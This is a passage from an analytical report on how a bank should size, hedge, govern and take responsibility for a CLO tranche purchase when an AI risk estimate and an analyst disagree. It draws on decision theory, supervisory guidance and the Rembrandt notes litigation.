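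Two banks with the same information could thus make opposite choices because of what they already owned. This is hard to defend as a principle, although the cost of trading sometimes justifies it. The rule is more useful as a first test. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternatives under every probability in the range, and subjectively rational if its worst case is at least as good as theirs. If a choice is objectively rational, it passes the first test and the committee can stop arguing about the estimates. If no choice passes, as with this tranche, the committee needs another rule and should say which one it is using.

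### When free information does harm

If a bank maximizes expected value, free information never makes its decisions worse on average. The cautious rules do not guarantee this. Suppose two models both give a tranche a 12% chance of impairment. Both also assign equal chances to court A and court B settling a dispute over its contract. In the first model, the risk is 20% if court A gets the case and 4% if court B does. In the second model, these figures are reversed. Someone offers to tell the bank, for free, which court will get the case.

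Without the answer, both models give a 12% risk, so buying is worth €0.36m even in the worst case. If the answer is A, the risk is 20% in one model and 4% in the other, so the worst case is −€0.40m and the bank declines. The same happens if the answer is B. Either answer leads the bank to refuse a purchase it would otherwise make, so it does better by not asking. The smooth rule can have the same effect if α is high enough.

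Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this aversion to information as a sign that ambiguity aversion is irrational. They argue that an ambiguity-averse person must either accept such problems or avoid them in a way that has its own drawbacks. For example, the person can make a plan before hearing the answer and keep to it, but that can mean letting money already spent affect a later choice, which economists teach their students not to do.

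The bank could commit in advance to buying, whichever court gets the case. That plan is worth €0.36m in both models, but the committee would have to stick to it even when its own rule was to decline. The bank could also use a range of 4% to 20% from the start. That would make its decisions consistent, but only by discarding the one thing both models agreed on.

This defect is real but avoidable in most credit work. The example depends on a fact that supports opposite conclusions under two models, whereas a duplicate on the loan tape is bad news under any model. Before a bank refuses to look at something, it should check whether the answer would support different conclusions under its different models. If so, it should probably investigate that difference.

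### The case for settling on one probability

Savage argued in 1954 that a rational person always acts as if using one probability for each event. The most important axiom behind his argument is the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, that amount shouldn't affect the choice between them.

Another of Ellsberg's urns tests this directly. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only because yellow now pays in both, so by the sure-thing principle the preference should have stayed the same. Some people correct their choices when they see this, but others stand by them. According to Ellsberg, Savage stood by his when last tested.

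Using one probability also has practical advantages. The bank can compare all its deals on one scale, free information is never harmful, and adding a third option never changes the ranking of the other two. For the tranche, the simple average of 14% favours buying.

Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the axioms require people to have a probability but don't determine which one. Consistency is a weak defence for someone who picks a figure arbitrarily and then risks a lot of money on it. Equal weighting isn't neutral, since the result depends on whether the bank averages percentages or log-odds. When a problem has come up many times, its history can justify a starting probability, but many economic events don't repeat in this way. Cont adds that few people have any experience of assigning probabilities to whole types of model.

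These are good objections to treating 14% as knowledge, but weaker objections to buying the tranche. The committee can buy without defending 14%, as long as it agrees that the analyst doesn't deserve almost twice as much weight as the AI. When small shifts in the weights would change the decision, a single probability helps less, but a wrong choice also has a smaller expected loss, because the expected value of buying is then close to zero.

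### Which rule fits which decision

An institution should usually start by comparing the possible loss with its capital. The tranche can lose €8m, which is 0.4% of the capital of a bank with €2bn. The bank could absorb that loss if it misjudged the risk. For a fund with €40m, the same loss would be a fifth of its capital, and two or three such losses at once could force it to close. The best reason to judge by the worst case is that an institution that has to close can't make the money back on later deals.

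The decision also depends on whether the bank could later reverse a purchase or a refusal. A mezzanine tranche can be hard to sell, so the bank should treat the purchase as lasting five years. Declining may also be final, because the offer closes. If similar tranches come up every month, the bank loses little by declining and can wait for better evidence. If it can buy part now and more later, the regret rule's €13m is a sensible amount to start with.

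How often the decision recurs matters only if the errors differ from deal to deal. Suppose a bank considers 100 tranches with the same terms and the same two estimates, and the AI is right about half of them and the analyst about the other half. Buying them all gains €17m on average, but a bank following the worst-case rule would buy none. If the two disagree about the chance of a bad period, however, the same assessor may be right about all 100. The expected result is then either a gain of €74m or a loss of €40m, and buying more tranches doesn't make the errors cancel out.

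| Situation | Rule | What it does with the tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss, many decisions, unrelated errors | Expected value at an averaged probability | Buys €20m |
| Affordable loss, few decisions, a purchase that can be split | Minimax regret | Buys €13m |
| Affordable loss, defensible weights, a stated dislike of ambiguity | Smooth rule | Buys €9.8m if α is 1.1, and more if it is lower |
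| One well-tested model with small remaining doubts | Robust control | Buys if θ is above 6.7 |
| Loss that could close the institution, or a seller who may control the odds | Worst case | Buys nothing |
| Existing holding that is expensive to sell and replace | Bewley's rule | Keeps it |

The bank with €2bn of capital belongs in one of the first three rows, so it should buy at least part of the tranche. If it already owns many tranches that depend on the same guess about a bad period, it should reconsider, and the committee should apply its rule to the whole group instead of approving them one at a time. Ten such tranches could lose €80m together, or 4% of the bank's capital.

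## Limiting the stake when acting on a doubtful assessment

Suppose the bank settles on the average estimate of 14% and wants to buy. The estimate may be wrong, and the tranche may fail even if the estimate is right. The bank can't remove either risk before the offer closes, but it can choose how much it stands to lose.

### A loss budget

The simplest limit is a loss budget, the most that the bank is willing to lose on assessments nobody has verified. The bank in the example loses €8m on a €20m purchase, or 40%, so a budget of €4m allows a purchase of €4m ÷ 0.4 = €10m. The budget would also reduce the €13m purchase under the regret rule, which could lose €5.2m.

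A loss budget doesn't depend on any probability, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree on the budget, and a confident assessment can't raise it. But the budget costs the bank €0.37m on average if the AI is right, because the bank earns only half the profit.

The board should set the loss budget before it sees any particular deal. For a bank with €2bn of capital, €4m is 0.2%. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, consulted on 12 sound practices for adopting AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the first four cover the governance of a firm's decision on whether, how and at what scale to adopt an AI technology. A loss budget is one way to put a number on that scale. The bank may want a second budget for purchases that rest on its analysts' estimates,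 which are also unverified.

### Stages, hedges, discounts and exits

The bank can also limit its risk by changing the terms of the purchase. The table compares the options on the assumption that a warning, such as a downgrade, appears in the first year for half of the tranches that will be impaired and for 10% of the others.

| Option | Largest loss | Expected value at 8% | Expected value at 20% |
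|---|---|---|---|
| Buy €20m | €8m | +€0.74m | −€0.40m |
| Buy €10m | €4m | +€0.37m | −€0.20m |
| Buy €10m now and €10m after a year without a warning | €8m | +€0.71m | −€0.17m |
| Buy €20m and pay €0.5m for a hedge that pays €4.5m on impairment | €4m | +€0.60m | 0 |
| Buy €20m at 98% of face value | €7.6m | +€1.14m | 0 |
| Buy €20m with a right to return it at 98% within a year | €8m | +€0.91m | +€0.26m |

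Buying in stages costs the bank a year's income on the second half. This loss slightly outweighs the benefit of waiting if the AI's figure is right, but waiting is clearly better if the analyst's is. The calculation assumes that the second half is still available at the original price, which may have risen because other investors can also see that no warning has appeared. At a 14% risk, a price increase of one percentage point would wipe out most of the benefit of waiting. The bank should also write down in advance what would stop the second purchase, because otherwise staging only delays buying the full €20m.

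Hedging and buying less can both cap the loss at €4m. Hedging is better if the protection costs less than 15.8% of what it pays out, which is the same as the break-even probability. In the table it costs 11%, but the bank may not find anyone willing to insure a single mezzanine tranche at that price. A hedge on an index of company debt is easier to buy. It would probably pay out in a bad period, which is the main subject of the dispute, but not if the tranche failed because of a drafting error. The protection also works only if its seller stays solvent through the bad period.

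A lower price improves the expected value but barely reduces the largest loss. A 2% discount is worth €0.40m, enough to offset an extra 4.2 percentage points of risk. If the seller accepts the discount unusually quickly, the bank should ask whether the tranche is at least that much riskier than it thought.

The right to return the tranche is worth up to €0.17m on the AI's figure and €0.66m on the analyst's, so the bank could pay the seller that much for it. But a seller who wants to shed the risk has little reason to agree. The right is also useless if the trouble starts in the second year or if the seller has already failed. A plan to sell in the market after a warning is much weaker protection, because nobody has promised to buy.

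### A tool that can only stop a deal

Some institutions may prefer one-way use, in which the AI can stop a purchase the analyst is willing to make but can't approve one itself. In the example, the analyst's estimate of 20% rules out the purchase, and if the AI's estimate of 8% was right, the bank has given up €0.74m on average.

One-way use biases the bank towards declining, because either assessor can stop a good deal. Take 100 tranches on the example's terms, half with an 8% chance of impairment and half with a 20% chance. Suppose the analyst and the AI each classify a tranche correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

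| Rule | Safer tranches bought | Riskier tranches bought | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst decides alone | 40 | 10 | +€25.6m |
| Both must approve | 32 | 2 | +€22.9m |
| Either can approve | 48 | 18 | +€28.3m |

The bank would do better to ignore the AI than to use it only as a veto. Each good tranche the bank gives up costs €0.74m, while each bad one it avoids saves only €0.40m, so to break even the AI would have to stop almost two bad tranches for every good one it stops.

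The result reverses if the bad tranches are much worse. If the riskier half had a 50% chance of impairment, each tranche in that half would lose €3.25m on average. Relying on the analyst alone would then lose €2.9m in total, while requiring both approvals would gain €17.2m. One-way use therefore makes sense for catching serious defects, such as a loan tape with duplicates. It also protects against sellers who design deals to get a low risk estimate from the AI, because that estimate can no longer get a deal approved.

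### Ten holdings, one tool

A limit on each purchase does little to limit the bank's total loss if it makes many purchases with the same tool. Suppose the bank holds ten tranches, each €10m and each with a 14% chance of impairment. Every holding is within the €4m limit, but the bank could lose €40m across all ten.

If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more of the ten are impaired is 0.7%. But suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the tool is wrong about all of them. In that case each tranche has a 40% chance of impairment, and otherwise each has 7.5%. The average is still

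0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 14%.

The chance of five or more impairments is now 7.4%, about ten times as high. The difference would not be visible in any single assessment, because each still gives 14%. The expected profit on the ten holdings is also the same in both cases.

The correlation behind this is only 0.14. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, the ten holdings spread the risk about as well as 4.4 independent ones. Even a thousand would spread it only about as well as seven independent ones.

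The limit therefore has to cover every position that rests on the same tool. How much the bank can buy in total depends on how strictly it reads the €4m:

| What the bank requires | Total across ten equal holdings |
|---|---|
| At most a 1% chance of losing more than €4m, with independent errors | €25m |
| The same, with a one-in-five chance that the tool is wrong about all ten | €14m |
| No chance of losing more than €4m | €10m |

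These totals ignore income from the tranches that perform. If the bank assumes independence and buys €25m, but the errors are shared, it has a 7.4% chance of exceeding the budget. Even the 0.7% is too low for real CLO tranches, since a recession would hit all ten however good the tool was. The strictest version is the easiest to defend because nobody has to estimate the chance that the tool is wrong.

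Using a second tool helps if its errors are unrelated to the first tool's. With five holdings depending on each tool, the chance of five or more impairments falls from 7.4% to 3.0%. But two products from different vendors may run on the same underlying model, or an analyst may adjust the AI's estimate instead of making a separate one. In either case, the bank should count the two as one tool when applying the limit.

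### Sizing by confidence

When the AI is surer about some deals than others, the bank could buy more of the tranches with lower risk estimates. The size of any error in those estimates would then matter much more than if the bank divided its budget equally.

The best-known formula for this comes from J. L. Kelly, who worked out in 1956 what share of capital a bettor should stake to make it grow fastest over many bets. The tranche gains 7.5% of the amount bought or loses 40% of it, so the formula gives

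(1 − *p*) ÷ 0.4 − *p* ÷ 0.075.

At a risk of 8%, the formula gives a stake of 123% of capital. At 14% the stake is 28%, and at break-even it is zero. A fund with €40m would therefore buy €49m on the AI's estimate but only €11m on the average. If it bought €20m and the true risk was 14%, its long-run growth would be almost zero, even though the purchase has a positive expected value. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, describes the formula as fragile to estimation error. Most systems that use it stake only a fraction of the amount it gives and start from deliberately cautious estimates.

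Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, show another way confidence-based sizing can fail. They distinguish decisions that use only the order of the scores from those that use their values. A bank that buys the ten safest tranches out of a hundred uses only the order, so it picks the same ten if every risk estimate doubles. But if the bank buys more when the estimate is lower, or applies a fixed cut-off such as 15.8%, its decision depends on the values themselves.

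They tested this on shares. Nine open models, all fairly small, read news headlines about companies in the Nasdaq-100, a US share index. For each company and day, a model predicted whether the share price would rise or fall and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers turned confidence *c* into a position in two steps:

1. They calculated 2*c* − 1, which is zero at 50% confidence and one at 100%.
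2. They multiplied the result by a scale, chosen so that the portfolio's volatility in 2021 would have been 5% a year.

The researchers did this once with the models' raw confidence and once with confidence corrected for how often the models had been right in 2021, and each version got its own scale. They then made no further changes and tested both versions on 2022 and 2023, including with the scales swapped.

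The scale chosen for one version did not suit the other. Using the corrected version's scale with raw confidence lowered risk-adjusted returns for eight of the nine models and raised average volatility to 11.8%, from 8.4% with corrected confidence. Using the raw version's scale with corrected confidence cut volatility from 9.8% to 3.3%. This makes sense if a model's raw confidence is 80% when it is right 60% of the time. Correcting the score cuts 2*c* − 1 from 0.6 to 0.2, so a bank that keeps the scale chosen for raw confidence takes a third of the risk it intended.

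Even a scale fitted to the right scores can miss the intended risk level. With raw confidence and its own scale, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran at 2.3 to 2.8 times the intended risk. The corrected versions with their own scales did better but still averaged 8.3% volatility, above the 5% target.

Pairing corrected confidence with its own scale raised the risk-adjusted return of the nine models together by 9.2 percentage points a year, from 2.7% to 12.0% before rounding. This is a large gain, but several results suggest that the better confidence scores explain only part of it:

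- When the researchers shuffled the records of which predictions had been right and refitted everything, they still got more than half of the gain on average.
- When they adjusted the scale about once a month to keep volatility near the target, the gain fell to 1.6 points, which could be chance.
- In a test on five of the models, with yearly refitting from 2022 to 2025, the gain was about 1.2 points, which could also be chance.

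The models also forecast poorly. They predicted the next session's direction correctly 50% to 52% of the time, while always predicting the more common direction would have been right 54% of the time. The 9.2 points are therefore weak evidence of what a bank could earn from a better system. The finding about scales should apply more widely, because it follows from the arithmetic of any rule that turns a score into an amount.

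The scale of purchases may matter more for CLOs than for shares. A share trader sees the portfolio's volatility within weeks and can correct a bad scale, which is why monthly adjustment removed most of the difference. The bank may not learn for five years that its CLO purchases were too large.

Suppose the bank sets the amount it buys in proportion to how far the AI's estimate is below break-even, and buys €20m when the estimate is 8%. If the vendor then updates the system and the estimate for the same deal falls to 4%, the bank would buy €30m, although nothing about the tranche has changed. After any change to the model or its calibration, the bank should run its past deals through both versions and refit the scale it uses to turn estimates into amounts. Until then, it should go back to buying equal amounts.

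The chance of being right is also the wrong basis for deciding how much to buy, because the ideal position depends on the expected payoff divided by its variance, as Singh and Rezaeimanesh show. When the tranche has an 80% chance of performing, 2*c* − 1 would have the bank buy 60% of the full amount, even though the purchase loses money on average at that chance.

### Many institutions, the same few models

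Ten banks that each hold one tranche can have the same problem as one bank that holds ten. If they all use the same tool, and there is a one-in-five chance that it is wrong about all the tranches, the chance that at least half of the banks suffer an impairment is 7.4%, compared with 0.7% if the errors were independent. Each bank may be well within its own budget, and none can see the shared risk from its own records.

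Model supply is already fairly concentrated. According to FIN.'s *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services*, a 2024 survey of UK firms found that the three largest providers accounted for 44% of the model providers they reported. FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) warned that reliance on a few pre-trained models could make institutions behave alike. But it found little empirical evidence so far that this affects markets, and no direct way to measure it. Few of the authorities it surveyed were collecting data on the problem. One indirect measure it proposed is the number of institutions using each widely used model.

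Central banks became more worried about AI in 2026. In June, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that AI agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI was deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. European Central Bank research published that month found that institutions using the same technology can face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*.

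Most of these warnings concern trading, where AI still has little independence. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that only 5% of asset managers surveyed this year gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. ECB simulations described in Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* also provide some evidence against simple herding, since agents based on language models were less coordinated than some other AI systems, though also less predictable.

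Shared errors in credit assessments don't require autonomous AI, however. If ten credit committees read the same 8% estimate, they may all buy, even though people make every decision, and they may all want to sell when a new version of the model returns 18%. A bank that expects to sell a €10m holding at 97% of face value plans for a loss of €0.3m. If the other holders sell at the same time and the best bid is 85%, it loses €1.5m. The bank can't see which models its competitors use, but it can ask its vendor which underlying model the product runs on. If that model is widely used, the bank should assume a lower sale price.

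A bank can also lose access to the AI tool after it has bought part of a tranche. In June, a US export-control directive led one provider to suspend access to two advanced models, abruptly cutting off European users. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB/Lagarde*, quotes ECB President Christine Lagarde as saying that the episode did not visibly disrupt the financial system, but that such a loss could become a massive threat if nearly every institution relied on a few models. A bank that buys in stages and uses AI to watch for warnings should therefore cancel the second purchase if the monitoring stops, because a lack of warnings would no longer suggest that the tranche is sound.

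### Reserves for an uncertain price

The EU already requires banks to set aside capital when they can't be sure what a position is worth, under rules detailed in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2015). These prudent valuation rules apply to positions that a bank carries at fair value, so they wouldn't cover a tranche that it holds to maturity and carries at cost.

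Under prudential valuation rules, a bank calculates a cautious value for each position and deducts the difference between this and the accounting value from its core capital. The cautious value is an exit price the bank can be at least 90% confident of getting, according to Forvis Mazars' *European Banking Authority on Prudential Valuations (PVA)*. One deduction, for model risk, applies when market participants may use different models or calibrations and there is no firm price at which the bank could sell, according to Better Regulation's *Article 11 Calculation of model risk AVA*. Where possible, the bank must work out a range of plausible values from alternative models.

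The tranche is worth €19.60m on the analyst's estimate and €20.74m on the AI's. Suppose the bank carries it at €20.17m, its value at a 14% risk. If every price between these values is equally likely, there is a 90% chance that the price is above €19.71m, so the reserve is €0.46m. If the bank thinks only these two values are possible, and equally likely, it has to use the lower one, and the reserve rises to €0.57m.

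Nobody can test the 90% confidence level for an instrument that hardly ever trades. In a discussion paper written before the rules took effect, the EU's banking authority, EBA (2012), accepted that banks can apply it to many instruments only by judgment, because data are lacking. A bank can also easily make the range, and with it the reserve, too small if it takes every valuation from versions of one AI system. At least one of the alternative models should come from a different source.

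If shareholders expect 10% a year on the bank's capital, tying up the €0.46m reserve for five years also costs €0.23m. That is more than the €0.17m the bank expects to earn at a 14% risk, so the purchase is no longer worthwhile unless the €1.5m gain already allows for this cost.

A bank that sets aside the reserve still needs the loss budget. The 90% refers to the price the bank could get for the tranche today, but the tranche can still be impaired over the next five years. If it is, a bank that bought the full €20m loses €8m, more than 17 times the €0.46m reserve.

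## Who answers for the decision and what to record

If the bank buys €10m of the tranche and the tranche fails, the bank loses €4m. Supervisors, shareholders or a court may then ask who approved the purchase, and why that person relied on an estimate nobody could confirm. Nobody can fine or dismiss an AI system, so a person or a firm has to answer for the decision.

The bank may recover little of its loss from the firm that supplied the system, because supply contracts often limit damages. If the limit is one year's fees, €0.2m, the bank can recover at most 5% of its loss.

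### What US supervisors expect

In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that US banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2 and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30bn of assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an "unsafe or unsound practice". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, defined that phrase in a separate rule this year. It said the aim was to give priority to material financial risks (OCC, 2026).

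An opinion piece in American Banker predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI, even if the guidance doesn't cover it. It also notes that the US Government Accountability Office found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. Banks therefore have some reason not to treat its replacement as optional.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions themselves) because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers only part of the system behind the 8% estimate. It excludes the language model that reads the contract but covers the simulation of defaults and payments if that software is conventional, since the simulation uses statistical and financial theory to produce an estimate. A bank could validate the simulation thoroughly and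 still miss a clause that the language model misread before the simulation started. The agencies leave oversight of the language model to the bank's ordinary risk management.

For the models SR 26-2 does cover, a bank should normally validate a model before first using it, but the agencies accept that it may have to use one sooner to meet an urgent business need. It should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the relevant people, and choose controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The bank can apply the same approach to the AI by telling the credit committee that nobody has tested the 8% and keeping to the €4m loss budget.

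The exception doesn't fit perfectly because it assumes that validation will follow, which may never happen for a five-year forecast. It could also become routine, because every offer has a closing date. If a bank cites urgency for 30 of its 40 purchases, buying on untested estimates is its normal practice, and it should set its limits accordingly.

The agencies also want "effective challenge" from people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. A junior reviewer who finds 15 duplicated loans but can't delay the deal meets only part of that standard.

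### How closely examiners may look

Generative AI got its own document in November. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" in their normal business. This is now the federal government's term for AI, as Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains. (The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework.)

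The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may use to place each use of AI in one of four tiers. For the tranche, they might look like this:

| Factor | The €10m purchase |
|---|---|
| Consequences of the decision | A possible loss of €4m, or 0.2% of the capital of a bank with €2bn |
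| Reversibility | Low, because mezzanine tranches are hard to sell |
| Customer or financial impact | Financial only |
| Autonomy | Low, because people approve the purchase |
| Data sensitivity | Fairly low, since the borrowers are companies |
| Explainability | Weak, because the stated reasons may not be what produced the 8% |
| Provenance | A vendor's product, perhaps built on another firm's model |

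According to Legal 500, the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, "high". The purchase most resembles assisted underwriting, so "high" is a reasonable guess. It remains a guess because the OCC sets no mandatory formula for combining the factors (Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems*, 2026). If the bank let the system buy tranches without approval, the use could move up a tier even though the model hadn't changed.

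Human approval lowers the risk only if the review is real. The National Law Review reports that the OCC expects a reviewer to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system proposes. Clicking a button may not count as review. Greenberg Traurig adds that a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight. An approver who signs 60 assessments in a 40-hour week has an average of 40 minutes for each, too little time to read a 300-page contract.

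Staff can also start using a tool for something nobody approved. An analyst might use an AI to summarise prospectuses, notice that its risk estimates look sensible, and begin quoting them to the credit committee. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that a tool approved for internal research may need another review before it affects decisions. Examiners may treat use outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The OCC also suggests keeping an inventory that links each use of AI to an owner.

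A bank generally remains responsible for a system it rents from a vendor. Greenberg Traurig notes that this includes AI built into a product the bank bought, even when the AI comes from a company the bank has no contract with. The National Law Review adds that a bank should consider whether its contracts specify who is responsible for errors and require the vendor to give notice of changes to the model.

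The agencies have also proposed guidance on outside suppliers, with comments due by 16 November. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the guidance would let institutions accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. That approach is sensible for a risk estimate that nobody can confirm, as long as someone with the authority to accept the risk does so in writing.

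The agencies have yet to give a fuller answer on generative AI. In April, the OCC promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation did publish a request in late November, but it concerns IT examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

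US regulators were already asking banks how they approve and audit the actions of AI agents, and whether people remain involved in key decisions, according to a Reuters report that Khaleej Times carried in October, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

### Named managers in the UK and duties in the EU

The UK's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes individuals answerable. Every senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. When the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

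A loss isn't a breach in itself, so a manager who approved the tranche after proper checks should be safe even if it loses money. A manager who let the bank buy one tranche after another on an untested number, with no limit on the total, would be harder to defend.

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many were locked out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but Abarca had not made sure that TSB questioned this properly. An executive who accepts an AI vendor's accuracy figures without asking how the vendor got them takes a similar risk.

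If a bank uses its own models to set regulatory capital, the Authority also expects it to put one senior manager in charge of model risk. That manager can ask to see every model the bank relies on, including those a trading desk rents for itself.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties are for "high-risk" systems and don't apply to an assessment of a CLO tranche. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individual people and AI that assesses risk and sets prices for their life or health insurance, but a CLO's borrowers are companies.

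For a pool of consumer loans, a lender's system that scores each applicant is on the list. A buyer's system that only estimates losses on the whole pool probably isn't, though it might be if it also scored individual borrowers. Even where the duties apply, a firm that uses a high-risk system may be required to keep its logs for only six months, which is far too short for judging a five-year investment.

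Other EU rules do apply to the bank. The due-diligence duties for securitisations are the same whether a person or a machine reads the documents. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that buys IT services remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. The revised banking directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026, also requires banks to record each senior manager's duties. None of these rules specifies how much checking is enough for a forecast that nobody can verify.

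### The Rembrandt notes

Australian courts have dealt with a similar problem, in which several firms relied on a model that the final buyers couldn't check. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO created the Rembrandt notes, which were constant proportion debt obligations. The notes promised high interest for ten years. To earn it, the structure sold insurance against defaults by companies in two large indices, covering up to 15 times the money investors had put in.

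If the structure lost money, it could sell more insurance to try to recover the loss. If only about 10% of the investors' money was left, it closed and paid out the rest. Once it had sold the maximum amount of insurance, a loss of 6% of the sum insured was enough to close it.

Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which advised councils on their investments, bought notes from ABN AMRO and resold some to 13 councils in New South Wales. The rating agency S&P had given the notes its top rating, AAA. The notes collapsed in October 2008, and the councils lost about A$16m, more than 90% of what they had paid.

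The councils had relied on LGFS and the rating. LGFS had also relied on the rating, and S&P had relied on ABN AMRO's model. One of the model's most important inputs was volatility, which measures how much the price of default insurance moves. A large enough swing could close the notes before they had time to recover. ABN AMRO gave S&P a figure of 15%, which S&P didn't check. The historical figure was about 28%.

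In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia found all three firms liable to the councils. S&P was negligent and published a misleading rating that no reasonably competent agency could have given. ABN AMRO was knowingly involved in this and misled investors itself. LGFS gave negligent advice and breached its duties as the councils' adviser.

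Jagot divided the councils' loss equally among the three firms, so each owed about A$5.3m before interest. LGFS had also lost money on the notes and won its own claims against S&P and ABN AMRO. The court rejected the argument that the councils were partly to blame. They needed a rating because the product was too complicated for them to assess, and for the same reason they could not check the rating they were given.

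Three appeal judges upheld the liability of all three firms in 2014, but took a narrower view of when a court can split a loss into shares. They held that Australian law allowed this for claims of misleading conduct, but not for some other claims, such as those for publishing false statements. A firm liable on one of those other grounds may have to pay the whole loss. The High Court of Australia took the same narrow view in a different case a year later.

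The AAA rating was a forecast, so nobody could have verified it in 2006, but anyone with the index's price history could have calculated the volatility. The rating's uncertainty did not excuse S&P for accepting a volatility figure it could have checked. A bank makes the same mistake if it lets its AI system take the recovery rate from the seller's marketing documents.

A bank with its own credit analysts would also find it harder than a small council to argue that it couldn't have known better. If it sells part of the tranche to clients and quotes the 8% to them, it is in the same position as LGFS, whose reliance on the rating did not protect it from the councils' claims.

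An AI vendor may be in a different position from S&P. S&P issued its rating for investors to rely on, whereas a vendor's contract may state that customers use its estimates at their own risk. Courts outside Australia may also rule differently.

### How blame changes decisions

Requiring a person to approve every purchase can hide the fact that nobody made a judgement, even though the signature appears to settle who is responsible. If the approver reads only the AI's summary and has never refused a deal, the AI system is making the decisions, and the approver takes the blame for a system they hardly control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

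A signature is still worth requiring because someone whose name is on a purchase has a reason to ask questions about it. Without a named person, the committee can blame the analyst, who can blame the AI. The named person should be whoever had the power to refuse the purchase. If the analyst says 20% and the committee buys anyway, naming the analyst as owner would punish the one person who objected.

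Signatures also influence people who see them. In the savings-bank experiment by Yang and colleagues, customers were more likely to follow the AI's investment advice when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments. The researchers concluded that human involvement made the advice more appealing, even though customers didn't think a banker and an AI together would give better advice.

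Those customers benefited because the advice was good. An analyst's signature under the 8% might reassure a committee in the same way, even if the analyst only passed the number on. The analyst should therefore sign their own estimate.

Blame also affects which deals people will support. Suppose a successful purchase adds one point to an analyst's career prospects and a failed one takes away 20. The analyst personally breaks even at a failure risk of 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, so they would rather turn down a tranche with an 8% risk.

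Now suppose the bank is more forgiving because the AI recommended the tranche, and deducts only four points for a failure. The analyst's personal break-even rises to 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, so they have no reason to oppose a tranche that they believe has a 19% risk. The bank's own break-even is 15.8%. To give the analyst the same break-even, the bank would have to deduct 5.3 times as many points for a failure as it awards for a success, whether or not the AI had recommended the deal.

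If the bank blames people only when they override the AI, analysts will learn never to do it. Imagine that, among 100 deals, an analyst has information the AI lacks about ten. Five of these have an estimated risk of 8% but a true risk of 20%, and the other five have the reverse. If the analyst corrects all ten, the bank gains

5 × €0.40m + 5 × €0.74m = €5.7m

on average. An analyst who says nothing loses the bank that money at no personal cost.

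If a bank blamed people only for following the AI, they would override it to look independent, and needless overrides have cost lenders money. After a failed purchase, the bank should ask the same questions whether the person followed the AI or overrode it, starting with what they knew and what they checked.

Pay can affect how much people want to know about an AI's prediction. In a 2026 lending experiment by Chan, participants who were paid according to repayment avoided explanations of the AI's predictions. They may have done so because they needed only a good prediction to earn money, while an explanation might have revealed something uncomfortable, such as a score that depended on the borrower's sex.

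An analyst on a CLO desk whose bonus depends on closing the deal has little reason to check whether the 8% depends on the seller's own figures. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the purchase should read the explanation, and the bank should record who that was. People may behave differently in an experiment than in a job, but this precaution takes little effort.

### A one-page decision record

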